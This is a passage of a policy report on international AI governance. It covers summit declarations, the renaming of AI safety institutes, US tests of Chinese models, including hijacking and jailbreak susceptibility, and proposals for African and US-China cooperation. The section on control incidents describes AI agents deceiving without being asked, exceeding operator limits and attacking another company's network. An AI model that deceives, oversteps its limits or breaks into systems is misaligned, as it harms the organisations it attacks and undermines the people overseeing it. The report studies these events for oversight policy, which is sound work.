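Six states signed, and all but France had already signed the Call for Control. The companies were the bigger addition, and they included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The French presidency said that no earlier declaration had contained company commitments to a coordinated international response. That claim seems overstated, because companies had already promised at Seoul to manage severe risks. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten companies had also joined ten countries and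 the EU in a session on testing at Bletchley.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in Macron's meeting, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* did not list their countries among the signatories. The article noted that the EU had no official representative at the meeting. Libnanews (2026) reported that the French announcement contained no timetable or penalties.

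Macron sees the problem more broadly than the Paris call defines it. In Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), he named dangers to children, democratic security and national security. He planned a separate charter on children for the following day, which kept the Paris call focused on the most advanced models.

### Security as a safe supply chain

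Less than two weeks later, the US and nine partners announced the San Francisco Declaration, in which security has a different meaning. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. The US-funded broadcaster VOA (2026) reported that the signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology that could threaten national security. They also want to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that supply chains rely on.

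The San Francisco Declaration defines the danger as somebody stealing the technology or cutting off the supply, whereas the Call for Control focuses on what the technology itself might do. A chip factory whose chips run a model that nobody can control could still be perfectly secure by the San Francisco standard.

The two aims sometimes support each other, since protecting a model from theft also keeps it away from criminals who would remove its safeguards. But they conflict when safety requires rivals to share information. The declaration came days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi, with shared warnings about AI incidents on the agenda. Asked about it, a Chinese spokesperson said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

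No country was a launch signatory of both the Paris call and the San Francisco Declaration. But Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined both the San Francisco Declaration and the Call for Control, so some governments see no contradiction between the two ideas of security.

### From a promise to an action

At the Seoul summit, companies and governments made separate promises about *thresholds*, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. The two sets of promises expressed much the same idea in very different wording.

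Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

Many of the companies published the frameworks they had promised. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so in early February 2025, just before or as the summit opened, which suggests that the deadline mattered. By METR's count, twelve companies had published such policies by that spring. The Seoul commitments do not explain all of them, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul.

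At least one company, Meta, also used its framework in a release decision. It assessed its Code World Model, the coding model that scored below comparable models on dual-use chemistry and biology, concluded that the model added no new frontier risks, and released it. The commitment led to a real procedure, but Meta wrote the framework, ran the assessment and made the decision. A stricter test of the commitment would be whether a company cancels a profitable model because it exceeds a threshold.

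Velasco and colleagues wrote that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also built on commitments from the summits. This may be the commitments' most lasting result, since the code explains how to meet legal duties that the European Commission can now enforce.

Ministers made a more cautious promise, to help identify thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They did not say who would write the proposals or what document would be published, and the Paris statement contains no thresholds. The EU has a legal threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations, but this measures computing, which only roughly indicates what a model can do.

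Twenty-eight months after the Seoul summit, the leaders behind the Call for Control wanted an institution that would convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the leaders had not specified those thresholds.

Besides the wording, the difference arose because a company can set a threshold for its own models alone, while 27 countries and the EU have to agree on a shared one. But the companies had promised a document by a deadline, so outsiders could see which companies had failed to deliver. The Paris call is somewhere in between, because anyone can check whether the public repository exists, but without a timetable nobody can say it is late.

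### Does vague wording help?

Diplomats sometimes leave wording deliberately vague so governments can sign despite disagreeing, a practice called constructive ambiguity. Stubb did this with the Call for Control. He would like a new UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But he left the body's form open because some governments have reservations about the UN, and he hopes the US and China will eventually join.

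The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration qualified their plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, including in their promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. This loose wording made it possible for both the US and China to recognise the possibility of catastrophic harm. The Seoul Statement of Intent was also cautious, but it led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and its joint tests.

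| Text | Who signed at launch | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the US, China, India and the UK, and the EU | — |
| Seoul Declaration | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US, EU | China |
| Paris statement | 61, including China, France and India | US, UK |
| New Delhi Declaration | 88 countries and organisations, including the US, China, the UK and the EU (later 91) | — |
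| Call for Control | Leaders or ministers of Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and UAE, and the European Commission's President | US, China, UK, France |
| Paris call | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway, plus companies and civil society groups | US, China, UK, Japan |
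| San Francisco Declaration | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, UAE, UK, US | China, EU |

The broadest texts have the most signatures, partly because their hosts invited more countries and partly because governments have less reason to refuse a text that requires little of them.

Vague wording can make governments appear to agree when they don't. One example is the word "mandatory" in the Call for Control. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that leaders had urged "binding safety measures". In the text, however, the leaders asked companies to develop protocols that include mandatory testing, and did not promise to pass a law requiring it. One signatory could read this as support for legislation and another as support for company policy. After the Paris meeting, Japan's Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed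 that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. She was at least open about a disagreement that a joint text might have hidden.

Vague wording seems most useful for questions that governments can settle later, such as whether a new institution belongs inside the UN. It suits thresholds much less, because an institution can't call states together when a model crosses a threshold that nobody has defined. The Cabinet Office said Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to make AI central to the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The US and China are both members, so the G20 could be a good place to start defining a threshold.

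## Why did the institutes drop the word "safety", and did their work change?

The British institute, the American centre and the Network all dropped "safety" from their names between February and December 2025, and the American centre changed its name again in autumn 2026. Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have kept the word, and Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, the month before the Network's change.

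### Britain chooses "security"

Peter Kyle, then UK Technology Secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

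Kyle still insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. Those statements are hard to reconcile with the founding plans of 2023, which included tests for social harms such as bias. Either the institute had done little of that testing, or it was now giving some of it up.

Ten days later, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle told a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, such as its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination. He also thought the change brought the institute into line with public expectations.

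The timing suggests other motives. Days before the renaming, the UK had joined the US in refusing to sign the Paris summit statement. Fortune (2025) found Kyle's language very similar to recent calls not to be risk-averse about AI. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. The promise to stay away from freedom of speech issues is easiest to understand as reassurance for Americans who associated AI safety with censorship, though ministers never said they wanted to please Washington or the AI companies.

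### America chooses "standards"

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made that association openly on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. In his next sentence, he promised that AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards".

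Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory. It makes more sense if Lutnick objected to rules for American companies but not to tests for dangerous abilities. However, the old institute had no power to impose rules.

President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in his first week back in office. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* linked the rebrand partly to worries about Chinese competition. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) predicted that the centre would pay more attention to the commercial potential of AI while still looking for vulnerabilities.

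In Lutnick's announcement, the word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. The department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Many people still considered loss of control speculative in mid-2025, so that wording gave it a low priority. The department also told the centre to compare American systems with adversaries' systems, look for backdoors and foreign influence in the latter, and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

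### The Network chooses "measurement"

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the Network's new name on 9 December 2025. The government attributed the change to the members' evolving priorities and the need for the science of testing to keep pace with AI. It didn't explain why the new name omits "safety", which was the part outsiders noticed, as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

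The new name describes the joint tests well, since they were mostly about methods. It was probably also convenient, because neither the British nor the American member still called itself a safety institute, and the US could support "measurement" more comfortably than "safety". The other members gained more than they gave up if the duller name helped keep the US in the Network.

### America chooses "super intelligence"

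On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". He argued that the technology was not artificial, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* reported that the order covers letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws. Trump also told agencies to stop acknowledging the old term wherever the law allows.

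The order's official rationale was that AI had advanced far beyond what its founders imagined 70 years ago. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) attributed the order instead to Trump's belief that AI had a branding problem, and cited a poll in which 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models. The White House still talked about the risks. On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed a voluntary accord in which AI companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment.

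Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. The order instead gives the term the existing legal meaning of AI, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to achieve goals people set. In federal documents, "super intelligence" therefore includes software that recommends films. This leaves officials without a short name for the hypothetical AI that worries many researchers. The meaning may change, since TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that officials had 60 days to propose a new definition.

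The American centre took its third name in October, but on paper only the vocabulary of its documents changed. The tasks listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Did governments "securitise" AI?

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that calling something a security matter is an act with consequences. In what they called a *securitising move*, someone in authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as the state, and asks for measures that normal politics would not allow. The move succeeds only if the audience accepts it, but the threat need not be real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep problems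 in ordinary politics, where people can argue about drawbacks and alternatives.

The British renaming fits the first half of this theory. Kyle talked about threats and protection, announced the change at a security conference, and brought in the defence laboratory and the Home Office. But he asked for no exceptional measures. The institute got a new research team but no new powers, and ministers explained the change in an ordinary written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The more alarming language came earlier, when the institute still had "safety" in its name and 28 countries signed a declaration about "catastrophic" harm.

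Lutnick came close to *desecuritisation*, which means returning an issue to ordinary politics, when he accused his predecessors of using national security as a pretext for controlling American companies. But he treated foreign AI as a security issue. When the centre published its first tests of Chinese models, he called the models "adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

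The US government took unusual measures in June 2026. In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the President wrote that advanced AI raised "new national security considerations". AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* lists classified benchmarking of AI models among the order's provisions. The same month, the government allowed only US citizens to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Restricting a company's product by nationality is the kind of exceptional measure the theory describes.

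The American centre had only a marginal role in that restriction, and its name at the time referred to standards and innovation. So the theory helps explain what the White House did to Anthropic, but it explains little about the names. "Super intelligence" is mainly advertising. The theory fits the Network's new name worst, because "measurement" makes a political subject sound technical.

### What the bodies published before and after

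The British institute kept studying much more than security in the usual sense. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the first grant scheme under the new name covered both misuse and human oversight and control of highly capable systems. The Alignment Project followed four months later. The institute has also studied sycophancy.

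Kyle's letter gave the institute political cover for research on loss of control and alignment. He warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and said that the country could not afford to ignore this possibility. He gave no similar cover to research on bias.

In the US, much of the "security" work began before the centre was renamed. When it was still the AI Safety Institute, NIST published draft guidance on misuse with appendices on chemical, biological and cyber risks. After the change, the centre also worked on problems with no special connection to national security. In 2025 it held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, and NIST (2026) published the findings.

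The centre's priorities changed more than its methods. In March 2026, its chief of staff listed five focus areas in a presentation by NIST (2026):

- Support the adoption of AI throughout the US economy.
- Shape the international environment to favour American AI.
- Track competition between the US and China.
- Support the secure deployment of American AI.
- Protect American AI from adversaries.

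Testing whether an American model could hurt the public fits under "secure deployment", but it is no longer clearly the main purpose. Most of the list would suit a trade ministry. A presentation may exaggerate the change, since officials tend to describe their work in terms their political superiors like, and the centre has continued to test American models. But tracking Chinese competition leaves a small centre with fewer people for its other work.

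### A definition of a control incident

The best American evidence that the work continued is the voluntary guidance that CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 16 October 2026. It covers incidents during the training and testing of AI agents, and addresses one of the oldest worries in AI safety in the new vocabulary.

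According to the National Law Review, the agencies defined an "SI control incident" as one or more AI agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards, whether explicit or implicit, must be ones the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. If no incident occurs but there was a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, the agencies call it a near-miss.

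An ordinary cybersecurity incident is an attack on a computer system or its data, whereas a control incident is caused by an AI system. A rogue agent breaking into another company's network would be both. A control incident can also involve no hacking, as when an agent spends money or contacts outsiders without permission.

Because the definition is limited to "uninstructed" actions, an action counts only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The attack that the US centre developed against ChatGPT Agent in 2025 would not count, because it relied on agent hijacking. The deception in the British institute's July 2026 runs probably would, because nobody had asked for it and the definition includes limits that the operator never spelled out.

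The definition covers more than loss of control. An event is a control incident even if an operator stops the agent within seconds. The broader definition is more useful for keeping records, since organisations can count and compare small failures without waiting for one they cannot stop.

It also shows how broadly "demonstrable risks" can be interpreted. By October 2026, several developers and the British institute had reported agents that exceeded their limits, so the problem was not speculative. But ExecutiveGov traced the project to a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan and a NIST workshop in May 2026, rather than to those reports.

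### The American tests of Chinese models

The clearest change is that the US centre now regularly publishes tests of Chinese models, as the AI Action Plan directed. The table gives the main results from four reports.

| Published | Model | Ability compared with US models | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Much easier to hijack and jailbreak |
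| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind | Cheaper than a similar US model on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About six months behind overall, four in hacking | Mixed safeguards |

For the first report, the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow an attacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

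These large differences matter to a business choosing a model for its customer service, but less to a determined criminal, who can download an open-weight model and strip out its refusals.

The centre also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Such results can depend heavily on the language of the questions. NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when the centre asked in Chinese and 7% when it asked in English.

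Testing for censorship is sensible, since millions of people get information from these models. But the centre tested for only one government's narratives, so its results can show that a Chinese model repeats its government's line, but not that an American model is politically neutral. It is also odd to count this work as security, because whether a model distorts political facts is a question of bias and free expression, the subjects that ministers in London had just told their institute to leave alone.

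### How far behind is eight months?

In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the centre used a method from exam marking called *item response theory*. It estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together, with AI models as the students. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, its chance of success is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

The centre then converts ability into points, and every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach about 99%, so easy tests hardly show the difference.

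The centre estimated the eight-month lag by finding an older American model of similar ability, GPT-5. DeepSeek's own tests suggested a lag of only about two months. The centre had chosen its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, which makes a mistake in its set-up less likely. On a private software engineering test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, but on three maths contests the two models were always within three points of each other.

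A single figure for the lag hides this variation, because the method gives each model one level of ability for all tasks. In another example, NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model about equal overall to an American one released six months earlier, but about equal in hacking to one released only four months earlier. The four-month figure is the better one for officials worried about cyber-attacks.

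### Are the tests fair?

The centre has a conflict of interest because it is supposed to encourage the adoption of American AI and also publishes reports comparing it with its main competition. Lutnick made this worse by announcing that the first report proved American AI "dominates". Readers can use the report's measurements without accepting his claim, but a buyer in Nairobi or Jakarta might reasonably wonder whether the centre would have published a result that favoured DeepSeek.

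It has since done so to some extent. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than the closest American equivalent. It also found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, and that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship and uses plainer language than the 2025 announcement.

The comparison of safeguards still has a weakness. The centre downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the American models with the filters their developers provide to the public. It warned that GLM-5.2 might behave differently on Z.ai's own service, so the comparison holds for people who download the model but perhaps not for Z.ai's ordinary customers. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved developing a working cyber-attack, and anyone who runs it privately can use it for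 such tasks.

This danger is the best argument for testing Chinese models, and it would exist even if the US and China were close allies. In 2026 the British and American bodies jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Kyle had told the British institute to test models from anywhere, so the tests alone don't show that the Americans put competition ahead of safety. At least one Chinese developer, Z.ai, shares the concern. It held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

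### Protection or narrowing?

The optimistic view is that the new names protected the old work, and that this was worth losing the word "safety". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the American change as a continuation of the institute's core mission, with support from both parties. The centre survived under a President who had revoked his predecessor's AI order, and it might not have done so under its old name, the AI Safety Institute. The British institute has kept its researchers and started a large alignment programme.

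Critics think the new names narrowed what governments count as harm. A month after his first article, Carvao (2025) argued that the American renaming marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. In Britain, The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the concerns of experts including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI. It warned that cyber vulnerabilities in these systems can themselves endanger national security.

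The optimists seem right about weapons, hacking and loss of control. Governments still fund research on all three, and have published more about them since the renamings than before. The critics are right about bias. If a frontier model marked down job applications from women, a researcher at the British institute could have argued in 2023 that studying this was part of the institute's work. Since February 2025 bias has officially not been a focus, and Kyle did not suggest that the programmes he named as alternatives would get the institute's early access to unreleased models.

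It is harder to say how much the renaming itself changed the institutes' work. DeepSeek's success would probably have led any American administration to test Chinese models, and the agent incidents of 2026 would have made control a priority whatever the institutes were called. But ministers excluded bias because they decided it was someone else's responsibility, and no new evidence about AI prompted that decision.

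## Whose risks and which countries are left out?

Critics were already complaining that frontier testing neglects everyday harms when British ministers told the AI Security Institute in 2025 not to work on bias. Institutes look closely at whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but pay much less attention to the effects of AI already used in recruitment software or police cameras. Most countries also don't belong to the Network, so they have little say in what its members test.

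### Harms that a frontier test misses

A critic can accept that AI might cause a catastrophe and still think the institutes test too narrowly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) reviewed the literature on evaluating foundation models and drew on interviews with developers, testing companies, academics and civil society groups. It found that evaluations are useful but cannot on their own show that a product built on such a model is safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

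Suppose an employer asks a model to rank job applicants. Whether women lose out depends partly on the model, but also on the employer's instructions, the records it supplies and whether anyone checks the ranking. A tester who has only the model can't see most of this.

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds an argument from safety engineering that before engineers can measure a risk, somebody has to decide which harms matter, and that decision depends on social values. A cyber range depends on such a decision as much as a test for discrimination does, although few people would dispute that breaking into a company's network is harmful.

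Companies have made many of these decisions so far. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, evaluators said that current tests serve companies better than they serve regulators or the public. Big developers have commercial reasons to test performance and any safety problem that could damage their reputation. This gives them more reason to check whether a chatbot explains how to make anthrax than whether it slightly underrates women's applications, which may never make the news. A public institute could test what companies neglect, so it is unfortunate that the British one has given up a subject that companies have less reason to study.

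The critics also worry about who does the testing. The Edinburgh Futures Institute at the University of Edinburgh published an essay arguing that no safety-critical field has ever learned more about a tool's safety by narrowing the expertise it considers relevant. The historical claim is sweeping, but the practical point is sound. A team of machine-learning engineers and former intelligence staff will probably be better at finding a security flaw than at noticing that a benefits office is treating disabled claimants unfairly.

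The AI Now Institute pointed out that the British renaming followed announcements that major AI companies would integrate their models into national security work. A security institute might well check whether such a system can resist hackers, but it is less likely to ask whether the state should use the system for surveillance. A technical body would also have no special authority to answer that question.

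### Should a small institute specialise?

The government replied that the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks. A spokesperson told UKTN (2025) that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". But Fortune noted that the institute had invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce biases when used in transport and emergency services.

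The reply is stronger as an argument about who should do the work. Employers have to obey discrimination law whether a manager or a computer program rejects the applicant. Courts and regulators can demand documents and order compensation, but the institute can't. They also see the settings where people use AI, which the critics say model tests leave out.

Specialising makes particular sense for effects on employment, which a critic quoted by UKAuthority wanted the government to study along with effects on inequality and the environment. No test of a model can show how many people employers will dismiss. An economist with payroll data is much better placed to find out, and moving that economist into an AI safety institute would achieve little.

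Bias inside a model is harder to hand over to an equality regulator. Such a regulator usually investigates one employer at a time, while a flaw in a popular model can affect thousands. The regulator is also unlikely to have early access to the model or a team that can examine it.

A basic test would also take little of the institute's time. Suppose a model shortlists 30% of applicants with men's names and 27% of otherwise similar applicants with women's names. A tester would need roughly 3,500 applications in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The tester would need fewer if they used each application twice and changed only the name. Software could send all these applications to a model in an afternoon.

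Regulators could use the result to decide where to investigate, and the developer could fix the problem before release. The result wouldn't prove that any particular employer had broken the law, because employers write their own instructions for the model and may check its answers. The government's Fairness Innovation Challenge doesn't check each new model in this way.

The small American centre can reasonably say it has no time for this. That excuse is weaker for the much larger British institute, which already studies persuasion and sycophancy.

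### A proposal for an African institute

Kenya is the only African member of the Network. No Latin American country belongs, and neither does India, which has its own institute and hosted the 2026 summit.

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at African universities and research organisations, proposed an African AI Safety Institute in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They found that only 26.8% of the states they measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Several African countries have teams that respond to computer security incidents, but at the time none of these teams hosted an AI safety institute or office.

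The institute is one part of a five-point plan. Segun and colleagues also want:

- policies that put the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages
- a yearly forum on AI safety and security at the level of the African Union.

The languages would be the most distinctive part of the testing. The risks that Segun and colleagues describe suggest other subjects to test, including election interference, hate speech and police surveillance. For instance, testers might ask a model in Amharic to write propaganda against an ethnic group, then have native speakers judge whether it refused and how convincing any propaganda it wrote was.

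Their evidence varies in strength. They write that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened the conflict in Ethiopia's Tigray region, but that war ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so today's models can't have played much part. The Ghanaian case is smaller but easier to connect to a frontier developer. OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments on its own social media posts around a presidential election.

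The surveillance examples mostly involve facial recognition, a narrow technology that testers of frontier models rarely examine. Ugandan police said cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists feared that the government would use the cameras against its critics. An African institute that took this risk seriously would have a wider remit than the British one. It would also need protection from governments that bought the cameras, which may be a good reason to set it up at the continental level.

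### Languages and access

Countries without a frontier developer are still affected by models that companies elsewhere have trained and tested, mostly in English. The Network's joint tests found that safeguards often failed against jailbreaks in Kiswahili and that AI graders were unreliable in several less common languages. The tests did not cover Hausa, Amharic or Yoruba, each of which has tens of millions of speakers.

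Filling this gap would depend more on human labour than on computing power. The Network's multilingual exercise used 699 English prompts. Translating them into 25 languages and testing two models would produce about 35,000 answers. At two minutes per answer, checking them would take about 1,165 hours, or just over a week of full-time work for one speaker of each language. The translation would take longer, and good tests also need prompts about local scams and politics, but a modest institute could still afford the work.

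Getting access to models is harder. An African institute could download open-weight models and test them without permission. For closed models, it could buy the same service as any customer. That is enough for many language tests, because people in Lagos or Nairobi use the same public version, filters included. The institute would need more than customer access to find out what a model could do without its filters, or to catch a problem before release.

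An institute in a small market also has less influence over whether developers fix the problems it finds. A developer may decide that repairing its safeguards in Hausa isn't worth the money, and the institute has little leverage to change that decision. Segun and colleagues describe a wider dependence on foreign companies, including Huawei's plans to spend $430 million on African data centres and the growing role of Microsoft, with its partner G42, in cloud services. A government that rents both the model and the servers will find it difficult to switch if the model does badly in testing.

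The Network could help without changing its rules. Kenya might write a test in Kiswahili and ask the UK institute to run it on an unreleased model. The software is already public, so the main obstacle would be getting the developer to agree.

### China, inside the declarations but outside the Network

China has signed three of the four summit declarations, starting with Bletchley, but it isn't a member of the Network. Some Chinese organisations do similar work. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a coalition of existing institutions rather than a new government laboratory. At first its main job was to represent Chinese experts in international discussions. Another organisation, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is led by the computer scientist Zeng Yi.

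The Chinese government published its main document on AI safety, the AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024 and updated it a year later. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) groups it with other Chinese policy documents that seek to balance development with safety and propose guidelines for trustworthy AI to address the loss of control, which is also a concern at the British institute. China also has binding rules on AI products, including requirements to label AI-generated content.

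Zeng and colleagues wrote for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. Their report is therefore a better guide to how China presents its policy than to how well the policy works. They favour a global system centred on the United Nations and criticise countries that use export controls to gain a strategic advantage.

Leaving China out of the Network doesn't isolate it, because China has also been building its own partnerships. It has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) described Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. That offer is attractive to governments that can't get early access to American models.

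The best argument for admitting China is that its companies make some of the world's most capable open-weight models, which people everywhere can download. Velasco and colleagues suggested in their memo on the AI summits that a core group be chosen partly by countries' AI capabilities and jurisdiction over leading developers. China would clearly meet both criteria. Zeng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University were among the memo's many authors, though not every author endorsed every recommendation.

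Former US officials have made a more self-interested case for talking to China, arguing that safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). But China would learn the same things about the US. A rival that sees a detailed test of hacking ability learns which attacks the testers consider possible and how to get a model to carry them out.

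Admitting China could also weaken the Network. The US centre's tasks include tracking Chinese competition, so its political superiors might pull it out. Other members might doubt that a Chinese body would publish a result that embarrassed a Chinese company. They could have similar doubts about an American centre that is supposed to promote American AI, but the US is already a member.

These objections apply mainly to sensitive tests. Three institutes compared their scores on school maths problems without giving away any secrets, and Chinese scientists could have joined them at little risk. Members already do more sensitive work in pairs and small groups. Inviting China to join measurement exercises, while keeping cyber and biological tests separate, seems better than full membership or none. The US would still have to tolerate this arrangement, which looks unlikely for now.

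### The US-China dialogue

The two governments have instead begun to talk directly. In May 2026 they agreed in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety. On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. This probably made it easier to discuss other subjects.

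During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, the US and China created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that both governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

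A channel between Washington and Beijing might help. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had attacked a Chinese bank instead, Chinese officials might have mistaken the attack for an American operation and retaliated. A quick message from Washington could have explained what had happened and how to stop the attack.

For this to work, both sides need to know when to send a message, and the White House did not define an incident. The US agencies' October definition of a control incident could be a starting point, but the two sides would have to add a severity threshold, because the definition includes failures far too small to concern another government. Beijing would also need some reason to believe the message, since a government that had launched a deliberate attack could also call it an accident. Technical staff at CAISSI and a Chinese counterpart would be well suited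 to judge such a claim, because they know how to read an agent's transcripts.

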